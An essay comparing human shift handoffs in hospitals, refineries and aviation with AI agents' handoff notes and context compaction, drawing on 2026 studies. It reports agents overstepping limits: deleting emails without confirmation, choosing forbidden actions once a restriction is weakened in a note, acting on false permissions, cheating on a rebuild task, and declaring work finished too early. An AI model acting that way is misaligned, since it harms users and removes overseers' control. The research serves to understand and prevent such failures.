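# Human shift handoffs, lab notebooks and engineering logs as precedents for agent notes

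## What a handoff is, and how agents came to write notes

A handoff is the transfer of unfinished work, and of responsibility for it, from one worker to the next. Nurses hand off their patients when a shift ends, ships' officers hand off the watch, and plant operators hand off a process that has to run overnight. AI agents now hand off work too. An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it run commands, edit files and read the results, often for hours, without a person directing each step. When a task outlasts one run of an agent, that run leaves a written note, and a new run with no memory of the old one continues from it. Hospitals, ships and control rooms faced this problem long before software companies did, so their experience is an obvious place to look for help, though how much of it applies to agents is less obvious.

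The Joint Commission (2017), which accredits American hospitals, defines a hand-off in its alert *Inadequate hand-off communication* as "a transfer and acceptance of patient care responsibility achieved through effective communication". The incoming person accepts both the information and the responsibility, so a nurse who does not understand what her colleague has told her can ask about it before she takes the patients.

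For coding agents, *Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) uses a thinner definition. A predecessor begins a task, a successor resumes it after an interruption, and the handoff is whatever passes between them about the unfinished work. This definition leaves out responsibility and acceptance. A program starts the successor, and the successor starts working. That is reasonable for a study of software repairs, where only the test results and the effort matter, but it is incomplete when the work comes with obligations, such as a step that nobody may take without permission.

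A session is one run of an agent, from an empty start to its end. When one session stops and another continues its task, the first is called the predecessor and the second the successor.

### One unfinished job and four kinds of record

Suppose an agent is moving a company's payment database to a new system. It has moved two of the five tables when its session ends. One test is failing, and the agent has not found out why. The company has also told it not to delete the old tables without approval.

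A successor that looks only at the database will see two tables in the new place and all five still in the old. If it runs the tests, it will find the failure, but not what the predecessor already tried. The order about deletion is not in the database. KC and Budathoki found a similar gap when they interrupted agents in the middle of real programming tasks. Taking over took the most work just after the predecessor had seen a test fail and made a first change in response, because the files don't show what the predecessor tested, what failed or why it changed the code. Successors that ran the same model as the predecessor and had only the files needed a median of 122 events (each an action or a tool result) to finish from there, compared with 99 across all the points of interruption.

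The next agent may break the order even if its predecessor writes it down. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tested what happens to a fixed restriction when one agent passes it to another. In one condition, the next agent received the restriction through a summary and did the forbidden thing in 30.8% of cases, compared with none when it received the restriction directly.

Four of the kinds of record that people keep on long jobs are relevant to the payment case. They differ mainly in purpose.

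| Record | Purpose | When the worker writes it | In the payment case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handoff report | Lets the next worker go on with the job now | At the end of the shift or session | Two tables done, three to go; one test fails, cause unknown; no deletion without approval |
| Running log | Lets anyone reconstruct what happened, and when | As events happen, with no rewriting afterwards | The time of each copy and each test run, with the result |
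| Laboratory notebook | Lets the researcher or a colleague check or repeat the work | During the work, failures included | Each attempt to explain the failing test, and what came of it |
| Engineering decision record | Explains a choice to people who may later want to undo it | When engineers make the choice | Why the old tables stay until a person approves |

A handoff report can follow a fixed format, such as the hospital schemes SBAR and I-PASS, or take whatever form the outgoing worker chooses. A handoff note is the text that a person or an agent writes for whoever continues the work.

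Agents' notes tend to mix these purposes. Mishra-Sharma (2026), in *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, describes how Claude, a language model made by his employer, Anthropic, spent several days writing a program that predicts properties of the radiation left over from the Big Bang. Claude kept a progress file, which he calls "a sort of lab notes". He recommends that such a file record the current status, completed tasks, known limitations, and failed approaches and why they failed, because later sessions will otherwise repeat them. The plan and design decisions went into a separate instructions file, which the agent could edit as it learned more. The progress file was therefore both a handoff report and a notebook, and the instructions partly served as a decision record. Prabaker and Wilson (2026), in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours Without Losing the Plot*, a talk by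 two members of Anthropic's staff, instead divide the material into a timestamped work log and a project description that the agents keep up to date. All of this is advice from practice, and Mishra-Sharma reports one project, with no comparison run without the file.

### Why an agent needs notes

A language model works from the text in its context window, which can hold only a limited amount. The window contains the instructions, every command the agent has run, the output of those commands and the model's own replies, so it fills up as the work goes on. Working on a task does not change the model itself. A new session starts with an empty window, so what the agent found out in the previous session is lost unless it is in a file or visible in the work.

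Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* compares the two main ways to deal with a context window that is filling up. Compaction replaces the earlier part of the history with a shorter summary, and the same agent continues. A context reset clears the window and starts a fresh agent with a handoff note. Only the reset looks like a change of shift, but in both cases a short text replaces a longer history. For this reason, Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, counts both as handoffs, along with the report that a helper agent sends back to the agent that gave it a task. That wide definition seems right, because after compaction an agent knows no more about the part it summarised than a new agent with the same summary would.

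Larger context windows don't remove the problem, because a model can use a long text badly. Prabaker and Wilson mention windows of a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) as generally available. But slhck.info (2026), the site of a programmer who works with coding agents, describes "context rot": the model's use of information gets worse well before the window is full, above all when the relevant detail lies among many others. The programmer still would not give a whole project to one session. Anthropic similarly advises that a model has a finite attention budget and does best with the smallest set of useful tokens. The Decoder, a technology news site, lists the company's three tactics for long tasks, each of which replaces a long text with a short one: compaction, notes outside the window, and helper agents that return only condensed summaries.

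Some jobs also take many sessions. Mishra-Sharma mentions an Anthropic project in which Claude took roughly 2,000 sessions to write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into something a computer can run.

### Engineers with no memory of the last shift

In *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (26 November 2025), Anthropic compared its agents to a software team working in shifts, where each engineer arrives with no memory of the previous shift. A harness is the program around the model that calls it, carries out its commands and decides when a session ends. Anthropic had found that compaction alone was not enough. Given only a request such as "build a clone of claude.ai", Claude Opus 4.5 did not produce a finished application, even over many context windows.

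The agent fell short in two ways. Often it tried to build everything at once and ran out of context in the middle of a feature. In the next session, the agent found the feature half-built and undocumented, had to guess what had happened, and spent much of its time getting the basic application to work again. Later in a project, the agent would start a new session, see that a good deal was working, and declare the job done too early.

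Anthropic addressed this by splitting the work between two kinds of session. An initializer session runs once, at the start. It writes a script that starts the application, a progress file that logs what agents have done, and a list of required features, each marked "failing". The list for the claude.ai clone had more than 200 features. The initializer also makes the first commit in git, which programmers use to store versions of their code. Every later session reads the progress file and the git history, makes limited progress and leaves the code in a state that a colleague could pick up. In Prabaker and Wilson's more detailed account, the session starts the application and checks that it works, picks one failing feature, builds it, tries it out in a browser, and changes its mark only if the feature works. The team kept the feature list in JSON, a strict data format, because its models were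 less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary text.

The comparison between agents and shift workers is a little loose. An engineer coming on shift doesn't remember the previous shift, because somebody else worked it, but she remembers her own earlier shifts, the plant, and which colleagues leave things out. An agent has none of these memories unless someone has written them into a file.

flyingpenguin's blog post *Solving Anthropic Memory Gaps in Long-Running Agents* makes a sharper objection. It argues that shift handoffs take place between workers with the same role and abilities, while Anthropic's initializer decides what counts as finished and what later sessions may not do, more like a parent than a colleague. The objection is right about the initializer, and it matters because, as Prabaker and Wilson suggest, an initializer that listed hundreds of features could force later sessions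 to carry out mistaken design decisions. The objection does not apply to the later sessions, each of which passes work to another of the same kind, so comparisons with nurses or watch officers fit those sessions much better than they fit the initializer.

Anthropic has since removed part of its own design. *Scaling Managed Agents*, its later post on a hosted service for long tasks, says that a harness contains assumptions about what the model cannot do, and that these "can go stale as models improve". For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks early as it neared the limit of its context window. The engineers called this "context anxiety" and added context resets to work around it. Opus 4.5 no longer had the habit, so the resets were unnecessary. Prabaker's talk places the change one model later, between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so the people who built the harness disagree about when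 the assumption stopped being true.

Handoffs continued after the resets were dropped. The newer harness ran as one continuous session with automatic compaction, so summaries still replaced history, and Prabaker and Wilson warn that such summaries lose detail and can drift. The resets, a remedy for a particular model, are outdated. Experiments on agents' notes may be outdated too, because most tested models that have since been replaced.

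### Where agents differ from people

An incoming nurse can question the outgoing one, and the Joint Commission's advice depends on this. ECRI's *Sentinel Event Alert Gives Eight Tips for High-Quality Handoffs* (2017) reports the advice that paper or electronic messages should not be the only channel, and that the two should speak by telephone or video when they cannot meet. A successor agent usually cannot question its predecessor. In KC and Budathoki's experiments, the predecessor model wrote its notes before the takeover began, without input from the successor. If the note on the payment database contains only "one test fails", the successor cannot ask which one.

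Agents also read fast. KC and Budathoki gave some successors the predecessor's full list of actions and results, so they started with a median of 87,000 characters of text, against about 10,000 for those given written notes. A person would need about an hour to read the longer version, which is too long for a shift change on a ward. The full list cut the successors' median number of events by 57% to 59% compared with files alone, while notes cut it by 20% to 46%. A short note may therefore matter less to an agent than to a nurse, at least on tasks of this size. On longer tasks, the full list would crowd the context window and cause context rot.

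The predecessor and the successor may be the same model. In human handoffs, the two people differ at least in experience and often in profession or workplace; PSNet's *Inadequate hand-off communication*, a page from a US government site on patient safety, includes handoffs from a hospital to a long-term care home. Two sessions of one model have the same training and presumably the same habits of wording, which could make a note easier to understand but could also lead the reader to miss exactly what the writer missed. Liu found that changing the agent did not hurt performance as long as the new one received the complete record, though his test worlds were small and artificial. The successor can also be a different model. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) studied programming tasks that passed mid-run between a cheap model and a stronger one, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with no message to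 announce the change.

Finally, an agent often leaves a raw record, the complete and unsummarised history of its work. A hospital chart is less complete, since it holds measurements and orders but not everything the nurse saw, heard and suspected during the night. Anthropic's managed service writes every event of a session to a log outside the context window. The program only adds to this log, and an agent can reread any part of it, such as what came before a particular action. Not every system stores so much, and after compaction the original messages are recoverable only if the harness has saved them. Even a full record may lack the agent's reasoning, which Liu left out of his. In the payment case, a successor with the log could look up the exact wording of the order about the old tables, while one with only the note would have to rely on the predecessor's wording.

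## What people and agents leave out of handoff notes

Hospital researchers have been counting what outgoing staff leave out of handoffs for about twenty years, and in 2026 several groups did the same for agents. The studies only partly overlap, because the hospital ones mostly cover facts about the patient and the agent ones mostly cover the user's instructions.

### What doctors and nurses omit

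Arora, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in *Communication failures in patient sign-out and suggestions for improvement*, interviewed 26 interns (doctors in their first year of training) about nights on which they had covered 82 patients handed over by other interns. American hospitals call this handover a sign-out. The interns described 25 incidents in which a poor sign-out had led to harm or a near miss, and gave 21 accounts of the worst such event they had ever been involved in. Sometimes the interns had not spoken face to face or the handwriting was illegible, but more often the outgoing intern had left something out.

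*Exploring a weak link in hospital care* (Today's Hospitalist, 2006), based on an interview with Arora, lists information the interns too often lacked, including active problems, pending tests and consultations, problems to expect overnight, and baseline examination results, such as the patient's neurological state. Without a baseline, a doctor who finds a patient confused at night can't tell whether the confusion is new. The interns also lacked the code status, which tells staff whether to attempt resuscitation.

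The twenty-five incidents can't show how often handoffs go wrong, because the interviewers asked only about the ones that did. *Consequences of inadequate sign-out for patient care* (Horwitz, Moin and Krumholz, 2008) used a larger sample of 503 sign-outs in 88 sessions among residents at Yale-New Haven Hospital. According to Contemporary OB/GYN's *Sign-out inadequacies during transfers really do endanger patients*, the problems affected patients or interns several hours later. They generally came from omitted information, which delayed treatment and made the work less efficient.

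Asian Hospital & Healthcare Management's *Communication, Challenges and Opportunities During Handoffs* cites a matched comparison in which preventable harm was more likely under a covering doctor than under the team that had admitted the patient. Omissions from the handoff note probably explain only part of the difference, because a covering doctor also hasn't spent the day with the patient.

Measuring what a handoff leaves out requires a list of what it should contain. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* (Huber, Moyano and Blondon, 2024) could use such a list because its handoffs were simulated. Thirty doctors at the University Hospitals of Geneva took over four patients on a simulated Friday evening, dealt with calls from a nurse, and then handed six patients to a colleague played by one of the researchers. Three senior doctors had agreed on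 the essential content for each patient. Participants passed on 51.9% of it on average, with individuals ranging from 16% to 68%. Only 37.2% of what they said was on the seniors' list, so they weren't simply saying too little. Supervisors had 6.5 more years of experience than residents on average and did no better.

Huber and colleagues then sorted the content by the parts of I-PASS: illness severity, patient summary, action list, and situation awareness, which covers what might go wrong and what to do about it. The fifth part, a synthesis by the receiver, did not apply. Nearly three quarters of what the doctors said was patient summary. In 54% of the handoffs, they did not anticipate any problems.

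That last figure makes the doctors look worse than they were, because the seniors' own list had no anticipated problem for three of the eight cases. In three of the other five, between 27% and 36% of the participants gave any warning. In the remaining two, about three quarters of the handoffs covered all four parts. So whether a doctor looks ahead seems to depend a good deal on the patient.

The seniors' list is also only one panel's opinion, and Huber and colleagues point out that individual experts often disagree with a group's consensus. Still, *Critical Communication* found a similar total using a quite different method. It used telephone calls to ambulance crews right after they had transferred a patient, and by the crews' account the handoffs had included 45.2% of the recommended content.

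### Why these things go missing

The hospital studies counted omissions more than they explained them, so some of what follows is inference.

Pending tests are easy to leave out of a handoff because the outgoing doctor reports findings, and a pending test has none yet. If the doctor doesn't mention a blood culture that is still in the laboratory, the incoming doctor may order it again, or nobody may look at the result when it arrives.

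Writers probably leave out the reasons for a decision because they seem obvious to someone who made it that morning. The closest evidence is about familiarity in general. In interviews for *Patient handoff from the perspective of nursing teams in hemodialysis units*, staff said they saw no need to pass everything on because they had looked after the same patients for so long. Huber and colleagues suspect that experienced doctors leave more unsaid, which would explain why the supervisors' handoffs were no more complete than the residents'.

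Other items take time to check. To describe a patient's neurological state correctly, the outgoing doctor would have to examine the patient again. It is quicker to leave the item out or repeat what was true yesterday, and interns in Arora's study complained of outdated medication lists. Time pressure makes this worse. The dialysis staff forgot things mostly on chaotic shifts, when there was presumably more to pass on.

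Anticipated problems are different because they require a forecast. *KVMem* (2026), a paper on giving agents very large workspaces, contains an argument that also applies to nurses. Because a summary leaves things out, two different histories can produce the same summary, and a reader who has only the summary can't tell which one happened. If the difference later turns out to matter, only a writer who foresaw this could have kept it. For example, two patients may be recovering from the same operation, and one of them once became delirious on a common sedative. Both may get the same line in the note, and the difference matters only if somebody wants to give that sedative at night.

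### Orders that agents lose

In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, reported that an agent had raced through her inbox deleting emails although she had told it to confirm before acting. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of failure in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent running the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion, and added "don't act until I tell you to". The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, a scripted message asked it to carry on but did not authorise any deletion, and the agent deleted emails in 30 sessions.

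Only 25 of the 100 sessions continued from a summary that still contained the order. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those (8%) and in 28 of the 75 whose summaries omitted the order (37%). Repeating the order in the first message after compaction reduced the total from 30 sessions to 13, so an agent may still disobey an order that is in its context.

Wang and colleagues call such an instruction a side constraint. It governs how the agent does the task and stays in force, but removing it would not change the goal. They wrote 15 side constraints and inserted each into long histories of chats, tool use and web research. The summaries kept 17% of the constraints on average. GPT-5.4-mini, the only commercial model tested, kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the material and the summary prompt.

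Length accounts for part of the loss. When the history grew from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, the summary stayed roughly the same size, so it had to cover about ten times as much material and had less room for each instruction. In the tool-use histories, retention reached about 90% at the shorter length and declined as the histories grew.

The experiment was a harsh test because many of its histories were separate conversations stitched together, so an instruction at the top could have little to do with what followed. The researchers therefore also tested 126 instructions that programmers had written into real requests for software changes. No summarising method kept more than 28.6% of them.

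Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, used larger models and found smaller losses. They took 44 sessions in which people worked with a coding agent, and had a model extract 269 instructions that still applied when compaction happened. The next summary lost 19% of these instructions overall. It lost 6.2% of those about features to build, 35.9% of those about how to work, and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone.

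Wang's retention figure was much lower, at 17%, but the two tests measure different things. Salle's instructions came from the live task, and over a third of them described the product itself. For a rule like "don't touch X", a loss of about one in three is probably the better estimate for a working session. That estimate depends on one model's judgement of the summaries, and a second model put the overall loss at 24.5%.

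In a separate test, the agents had to rebuild an existing program from scratch under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The prompt for the summary explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, but on average GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 of the three rules each time, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76, and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51. Newer models have since replaced all of them, and the spread suggests that some of this loss depends on the model. The missing rules did not cause the cheating that the researchers saw, which began before the first compaction.

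Salle and colleagues suspect that a model drops the rules first because it writes down what it needs in order to continue, and it needs the rules only to continue correctly. *You don't need long context* (2026) draws a different explanation from its developers' experience of summarising, which is that models try to give all facts equal weight and overemphasise whatever the history repeats. Wang and colleagues' results fit this second explanation fairly well. Repeating an instruction helped it to survive, although the gain had levelled off by about 30 repetitions, and an instruction near the end of the history usually did better than one at the start. A rule that the user states only once, in the first message, is therefore less likely to survive.

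The models can recognise such rules when that is their only task. Wang and colleagues had a small model read the user's messages and keep a list of standing instructions, and the list held more than 90% of them. When the summarising models were told to preserve every instruction, retention stayed below 40% on the chat material. The loss seems to come from using one short text both to report progress and to carry the rules.

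In the payment case, the note would probably leave out the instruction about deletion, which is the only line the successor could not recover from the database or the tests. This omission would also do the most damage, because a successor that has moved all five tables will see five old ones that look safe to delete.

People lose this kind of instruction too. Code status is one example, because nobody can see it by examining the patient. One dialysis technician started the second shift without being told that a patient was not to have heparin, the drug that keeps blood from clotting in the machine.

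### Orders that survive in a weaker form

The handoff could also weaken the order about the old tables, so that the successor no longer reads it as an order. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* is mostly about this problem. Each test case has a fixed restriction, such as a ban on sending a document that still lacks security approval. One model call reads the full record and identifies the restriction. A second writes the handoff, and a third chooses an action from the handoff and the goal, without seeing the policy. The main experiment contained 1,296 cases and six configurations of five models, among them GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek V4 Pro and two sizes of Qwen3.5. The first call had identified the restriction correctly in every case, so any loss happened afterwards.

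| How the restriction reached the next agent | Cases | Kept its force | Agent chose the forbidden action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated directly | 120 | 100% | 0% |
| Light summary | 48 | 75% | 0% |
| Ordinary handoff, two simulated steps | 48 | 0% | 54.2% |
| Writer leaves the approval for the next agent to settle | 120 | 23.3% | 60.8% |

The weakened notes often still mentioned the approval. In one, the writer said it was a formality that someone could complete later, and that it should not keep them from meeting the deadline. The next agent acknowledged that the approval was missing and asked to send the document anyway.

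These rates are closer to a worst case than to an estimate of everyday practice. The tasks were artificial, and several conditions deliberately added pressure, such as a deadline or a plan already under way. More importantly, the agent that chose the action had instructions to treat an explicit block as binding and a caveat as not binding, so it was following those instructions when it acted against a restriction that the writer had turned into a caveat. Models also differed a great deal. Across all conditions, DeepSeek V4 Pro with extended reasoning chose the forbidden action in 58.3% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini never did.

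In matched cases with damaged notes, the next agent chose the forbidden action 81.2% of the time. Adding only a label that marked the restriction as a stop reduced this to zero. Adding only the unmet condition, that a certain approval was missing, left it at 73.4%. For the payment database, "approval for the old tables is outstanding" is therefore a poor substitute for "do not delete the old tables until a person approves". A prompt that told the agent to check its authorisation reduced forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%, but it left the notes damaged for the next reader.

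A writer can also drop the latest change to a permission. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, looked instead for permissions and requirements that an agent's summary added without support in the record. These were uncommon. Two AI readers confirmed unsupported restrictions in 1.2% and 2.4% of the summaries by two small open models, and unsupported permissions in 0.1% and 1.3%.

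Of the 42 false permissions that Chu traced in the later tests, 18 had once been true. Somebody had approved the action and then withdrawn the approval, which was still listed as valid in the summary. In one case, an approver agreed to a rename at the first step and withdrew at the third, and the model wrote that he had approved it with a condition. When Chu replaced the false sentences with neutral filler, the number of runs with unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 out of 120. Chu planned that comparison after the fact, and the fall was smaller in a later set, from 17 to 11 out of 48.

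### Which omissions agents share with people

Researchers have repeatedly shown that agents lose standing orders, across different models and in both real and artificial sessions. These studies provide less evidence that agents omit the other things that doctors leave out.

Pending items are the closest parallel between human and agent handoffs. In Chu's development runs, the AI readers confirmed nine false permissions among some 5,600 summaries. In eight of them, the model had either stretched an approval for one record to cover others or called a pending request approved. Reporting a pending matter as settled is worse than leaving it out, but it was very rare here. Chu's count covers only approvals, so it leaves out the agent's equivalent of a pending blood culture, such as a long test run that the previous agent started but never saw finish.

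Agents also seem to write from memory. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traces 35 failed runs back to the action that caused the failure, and in 29 of them the agent was carrying out a specific entry in a summary. The summary does not show which entries came from the environment and which the summarising model inferred, so the agent treats both as facts. This resembles the out-of-date medication list, except that a doctor may remember that her colleague copies old lists. The developers of Hermes, an open-source agent, put a notice before every summary telling the agent to treat it as background, not as active instructions. That may help against invented entries, but it could also make the agent less likely to follow a genuine order.

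The experiments give only a hint about what happens when agents' summaries leave out reasons. Salle and colleagues deleted the model's earlier reasoning before it wrote the summary, then had it continue an attempt to reproduce a research paper. GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43, so its earlier reasoning was worth keeping, but Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex did no worse without theirs. The result doesn't show how often a summary written from the whole history leaves the reasons out.

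None of these experiments measured whether agents' notes mention anticipated problems. The argument about two histories with one summary and the tendency to write down whatever the next step requires both give reason to expect the same gap in agents. The Geneva design would suit agents well. Experts could list the warnings a successor should receive at a given point in a task, then count how many appear in the note. They would need to include some cases that call for no warnings.

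## How readers misread notes that seemed clear to the writer

Incoming workers sometimes miss or misunderstand information that the outgoing worker did pass on. Chang, Arora and colleagues (2010), in *Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication*, measured how often this happened among interns on the children's wards at the University of Chicago. They asked each outgoing intern to predict what the incoming intern would name as the most important information about each patient, and why it mattered. Then they asked the incoming intern what that information was and why it mattered. They held 52 interviews, 59% of those possible, covering 72 patients.

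In 60% of cases, the most important item did not get through to the incoming intern, although the outgoing intern believed it had. The two interns also gave different reasons for 60% of the items, such as why a patient was on a particular drug. Both still rated the handoffs highly.

These interns worked under good conditions. According to UChicago Medicine's *Communication often fumbled during patient hand-offs in hospital* (2010), they talked for 10 to 15 minutes in a dedicated room, with more experienced doctors supervising. They also had the written handoffs in front of them during the interviews, so forgetting can't be the whole explanation. But Chang and colleagues measured whether the two interns agreed about what mattered, so a handoff could count as a failure if the incoming intern had heard about a problem but thought it minor. The 60% therefore probably includes some cases where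 the incoming intern learned of the problem but not how important it was.

To-do items got through 65% of the time and anticipatory guidance ("if this happens, do that") 69%, but plain knowledge items only 38%. A likely reason is that a task shows the reader why the information matters. An intern who reads "His potassium is low" has to decide what to do about it and how soon, while "Check his potassium again at midnight" specifies both.

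### Why writers overestimate their own clarity

Chang and colleagues attribute these misreadings to egocentric thinking. A speaker judges whether a message is clear using everything she knows, including things the listener has never heard. An intern who writes "watch his breathing" remembers the patient's bad fifteen minutes at three in the morning, so the note seems clear to her, but her colleague has only the three words. Rereading the note won't show her what is missing, because she remembers the episode each time.

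Boaz Keysar, the psychologist on the project, told UChicago Medicine that such misunderstandings are more common when the stakes are high, contrary to what one might expect. The study had no low-stakes group for comparison, so it can't support that claim, but high stakes did not prevent the problem. In Today's Hospitalist's *Problems with handoffs*, Vineet Arora said that doctors use vague language and assume that others know what they are talking about.

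In *Shift Handover*, a paper for chemical engineers, Ross argues that readers construct a meaning from the words and act on it, because nobody can transfer meaning directly. He adds that the incoming person is badly placed to find the gaps, because that person doesn't know which questions to ask. Ross considers the face-to-face conversation the most important part of a handover, even though he works for a company that sells logbook software.

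Agents that write notes have a similar problem. The writer has its session's whole history in its context window, where "the failing test" refers to something definite. In a pilot for *The Agent Board* (2026), the researchers told an agent in the middle of moving database tables to leave a note for a reader who could not see its conversation. A successor then had to state the job's identifier, the number of tables moved, the next table and a flag. It got all four right in 20 of 20 runs when the history was short, in 15 when it was five times as long, and in 1 when it was twenty times as long. In 17 of the 19 failures with the longest history, only the number of tables was missing, because the writer had left it out of the note despite having been told that the reader couldn't see its conversation. When the researchers gave the writer a checklist of facts to include, the successor got all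 four right every time.

The successors in those 17 runs left the missing number blank. People often fill such gaps by guessing, without realizing it, as two well-documented accidents show.

### A refinery logbook

On 23 March 2005 an explosion and fire followed the startup of a processing unit at BP's refinery in Texas City. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) reconstructed the shift change before it in its *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007). During the night, the lead operator had begun to fill part of the unit with raffinate, a flammable liquid hydrocarbon. He filled a tall separation tower as well as the heat exchangers and pipes connected to it, and then stopped so that the day shift could continue. He left about an hour early, after briefly telling his supervisor and another operator what he had done. The logbook in the central control room contained this line:

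> ISOM: Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with.

ISOM was the unit, and "to pack" is refinery jargon for filling equipment with product. The first "raff" is the liquid, and the second seems to be the section of the unit that handles it. The line was meant to record that the section was full. The day operator thought only the tower contained liquid, and he later testified that he had not known the exchangers and pipes were filled too. He did talk to the operator he was relieving, but that operator had not done the filling and could add little to the logbook.

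The misreading may have mattered because, in the day operator's experience, the tower's level dropped when the pumps started and liquid ran into the connected equipment. Someone who believes that the equipment is empty will expect this drop and accept a high starting level. When the day operator started circulating the liquid, he saw a reading of 97% and thought it normal, although the startup procedure specified 50%. The logbook line may have encouraged him, but this is an inference, since operators at the plant routinely ran the tower well above 50%.

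A better logbook entry might not have prevented the explosion. Later that morning, operators understood a spoken instruction about storage in two ways, and the valve that should have let liquid out of the tower stayed shut for about three hours. The level gauge measured only the bottom nine feet of the 170-foot tower. Shortly after one o'clock, the gauge showed 7.9 feet when the liquid was at 158 feet.

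But the shift change would have been easy to improve. The startup procedure listed steps for operators to mark off, but the night lead operator had not used it, so the day shift had no exact record of how far he had got. He could also have written "Filled tower to 99% on the gauge, also exchangers and pipes; pumps off, outlet valve closed". Better still, he could have stayed to tell the day operator himself. He didn't have to, because BP had no requirement for what operators had to communicate at shift change, as Ross points out.

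### A note about fuel gauges

In July 1983 Air Canada Flight 143, a Boeing 767, ran out of fuel in flight and glided to a disused military airfield at Gimli, Manitoba, where everyone got out safely. The Board of Inquiry (1985), led by Justice George Lockwood, traced part of the cause to an entry in the aircraft's logbook.

A two-channel processor drove the fuel gauges. In Edmonton, a technician named Conrad Yaremko found all three gauges blank. He pulled the circuit breaker for the faulty second channel, and the gauges came back on. His log entry began "FOUND FUEL QTY IND BLANK - CH 2 @ FAULT". He also recorded, in the same abbreviated style, that he had pulled and tagged the breaker and that the crew had to measure the fuel by hand before departure. He meant that the manual check made up for the lost backup channel and that the gauges had been blank but now worked, though he did not write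 that they were working again.

The next day, two technicians in Montreal read the entry and wrongly concluded that the aircraft had arrived with blank gauges. One of them, Jean Ouellet, couldn't see why anyone would have pulled the breaker. He pushed it back in to run a test, and the gauges went blank. Then the fueller arrived, and Ouellet forgot to pull the breaker again, so the gauges stayed blank. He wrote in the log that the fuel indicators were unserviceable but didn't mention that the fault had changed since Edmonton.

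Captain Pearson, who was taking over the aircraft, had met its previous captain near the car park and come away thinking it had been flying without gauges for more than a day. The cockpit looked as he expected, and the two log entries seemed to confirm his belief.

The fuel shortage came from a separate mistake. The crews converted litres using the factor for pounds, but the aircraft measured fuel in kilograms, so they took off with about half the fuel they thought they had. Working gauges would have given them another chance to notice. The inquiry thought people might not have made these mistaken assumptions if Yaremko had added that the gauges came back when he pulled the breaker. An instruction to leave the breaker out would have helped too, since a tag alone did not stop Ouellet.

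A maintenance superintendent told the inquiry that he understood Yaremko's entry because it was written the way one maintenance man writes to another, but he could not make sense of Ouellet's. Shared jargon therefore prevents fewer misreadings than it seems to. Agents are likely to rely on it too, because the writer and the reader are often the same model.

### Holding on to the first account

The people in Montreal had evidence that the gauges had been working. When Ouellet first entered the cockpit, he noticed two zeros on the centre tank's gauge, which a blank gauge would not show. His colleague had never seen an aircraft leave with blank gauges, but supposed that the maintenance centre knew about it. Pearson looked up the list of faults the aircraft could legally fly with, saw that blank gauges were not allowed, and wrongly assumed that the maintenance centre had overruled the list. He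 later testified that "every single thing that happened in relation to this problem only reinforced my belief".

This is anchoring, in which a person holds on to the first account he receives and fits later evidence to it. In a hospital the usual anchor is the outgoing doctor's diagnosis. If the handoff note contains "pneumonia", the incoming doctor may take a new fever as a sign that the pneumonia is getting worse, while a doctor without the note would consider other causes. Chang and colleagues' finding about reasons suggests why this is hard to correct. A doctor who doesn't know why her colleague settled on pneumonia can't tell how strong the case for it was, or what would count against it.

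Psychologists have measured the Einstellung effect, a close relative of anchoring. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the experiments. In one, from 1942, people who had solved problems by one method kept using it when a simpler one was available. In the other, from 2008, chess experts who knew a familiar solution kept attending to it while reporting that they were looking for a better one. The second result is more worrying for handoffs because the players were trying to keep an open mind. Neither experiment involved a handoff, though, so they can't show how often doctors keep a colleague's wrong diagnosis.

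### Successors whose notes are out of date

An agent's note can become wrong after the agent stops, for instance if a person changes the system overnight. A careful successor would notice the conflict and trust the current evidence. In 2026 several groups tested whether agents do this and found that it depended a good deal on how obvious the conflict was.

*The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) tested four sizes of the open model Qwen3 by giving each an outdated stored note, such as one that put a meeting in Room A, together with a current calendar entry for Room B. The smallest model followed the note in 19% of cases, and the three larger ones almost never did.

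Then the researchers made the outdated note look newer than the calendar entry. When given the most convincing version, the largest model followed the note every time. Dating the note one day later was enough to cause the change, and a separate test showed that the larger models could read the dates correctly. Preferring the later date is a sensible rule, but the date on a note shows when somebody wrote it, which may be long after anybody checked the fact. A handoff note is usually the last thing a predecessor writes, so it will tend to carry a later date than the test results it describes. Removing the label that marked the text as notes raised the models' reliance on it by 23 to 39 percentage points. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the researchers put all the information into one prompt instead of letting an agent look things up.

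*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could work out for themselves that a new fact conflicted with an old one. In one example, a user mentions that he cycles to work every day and, months later, that he has broken his leg, without connecting the two. The benchmark has 400 such cases in conversations of up to 150,000 tokens, with three questions about each. One is whether the old fact still holds. Another presupposes that it does, for example by requesting a maintenance plan for the bicycle he rides every day. The third is an ordinary request, such as a commuting plan for the week, that a model can answer well only if it accounts for the change.

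Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall accuracy, at 55.2%, and GPT-5.4 scored 15.7%. Where the old and new statements concerned the same fact, Gemini recognised the change 92% of the time when asked directly, applied it in 71% of ordinary requests, and resisted the false assumption in only 30% of questions that contained one. Qwen3.5-27B scored 76% on the direct questions and 4% on those with a false assumption.

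That drop matters for handoffs because notes contain many assumptions that the successor isn't asked to question. For example, "Continue with the next table" implies that the earlier tables are fine. STALE uses chats about everyday life, selected because the contradiction is hard to spot, so the percentages themselves probably don't carry over to notes about work.

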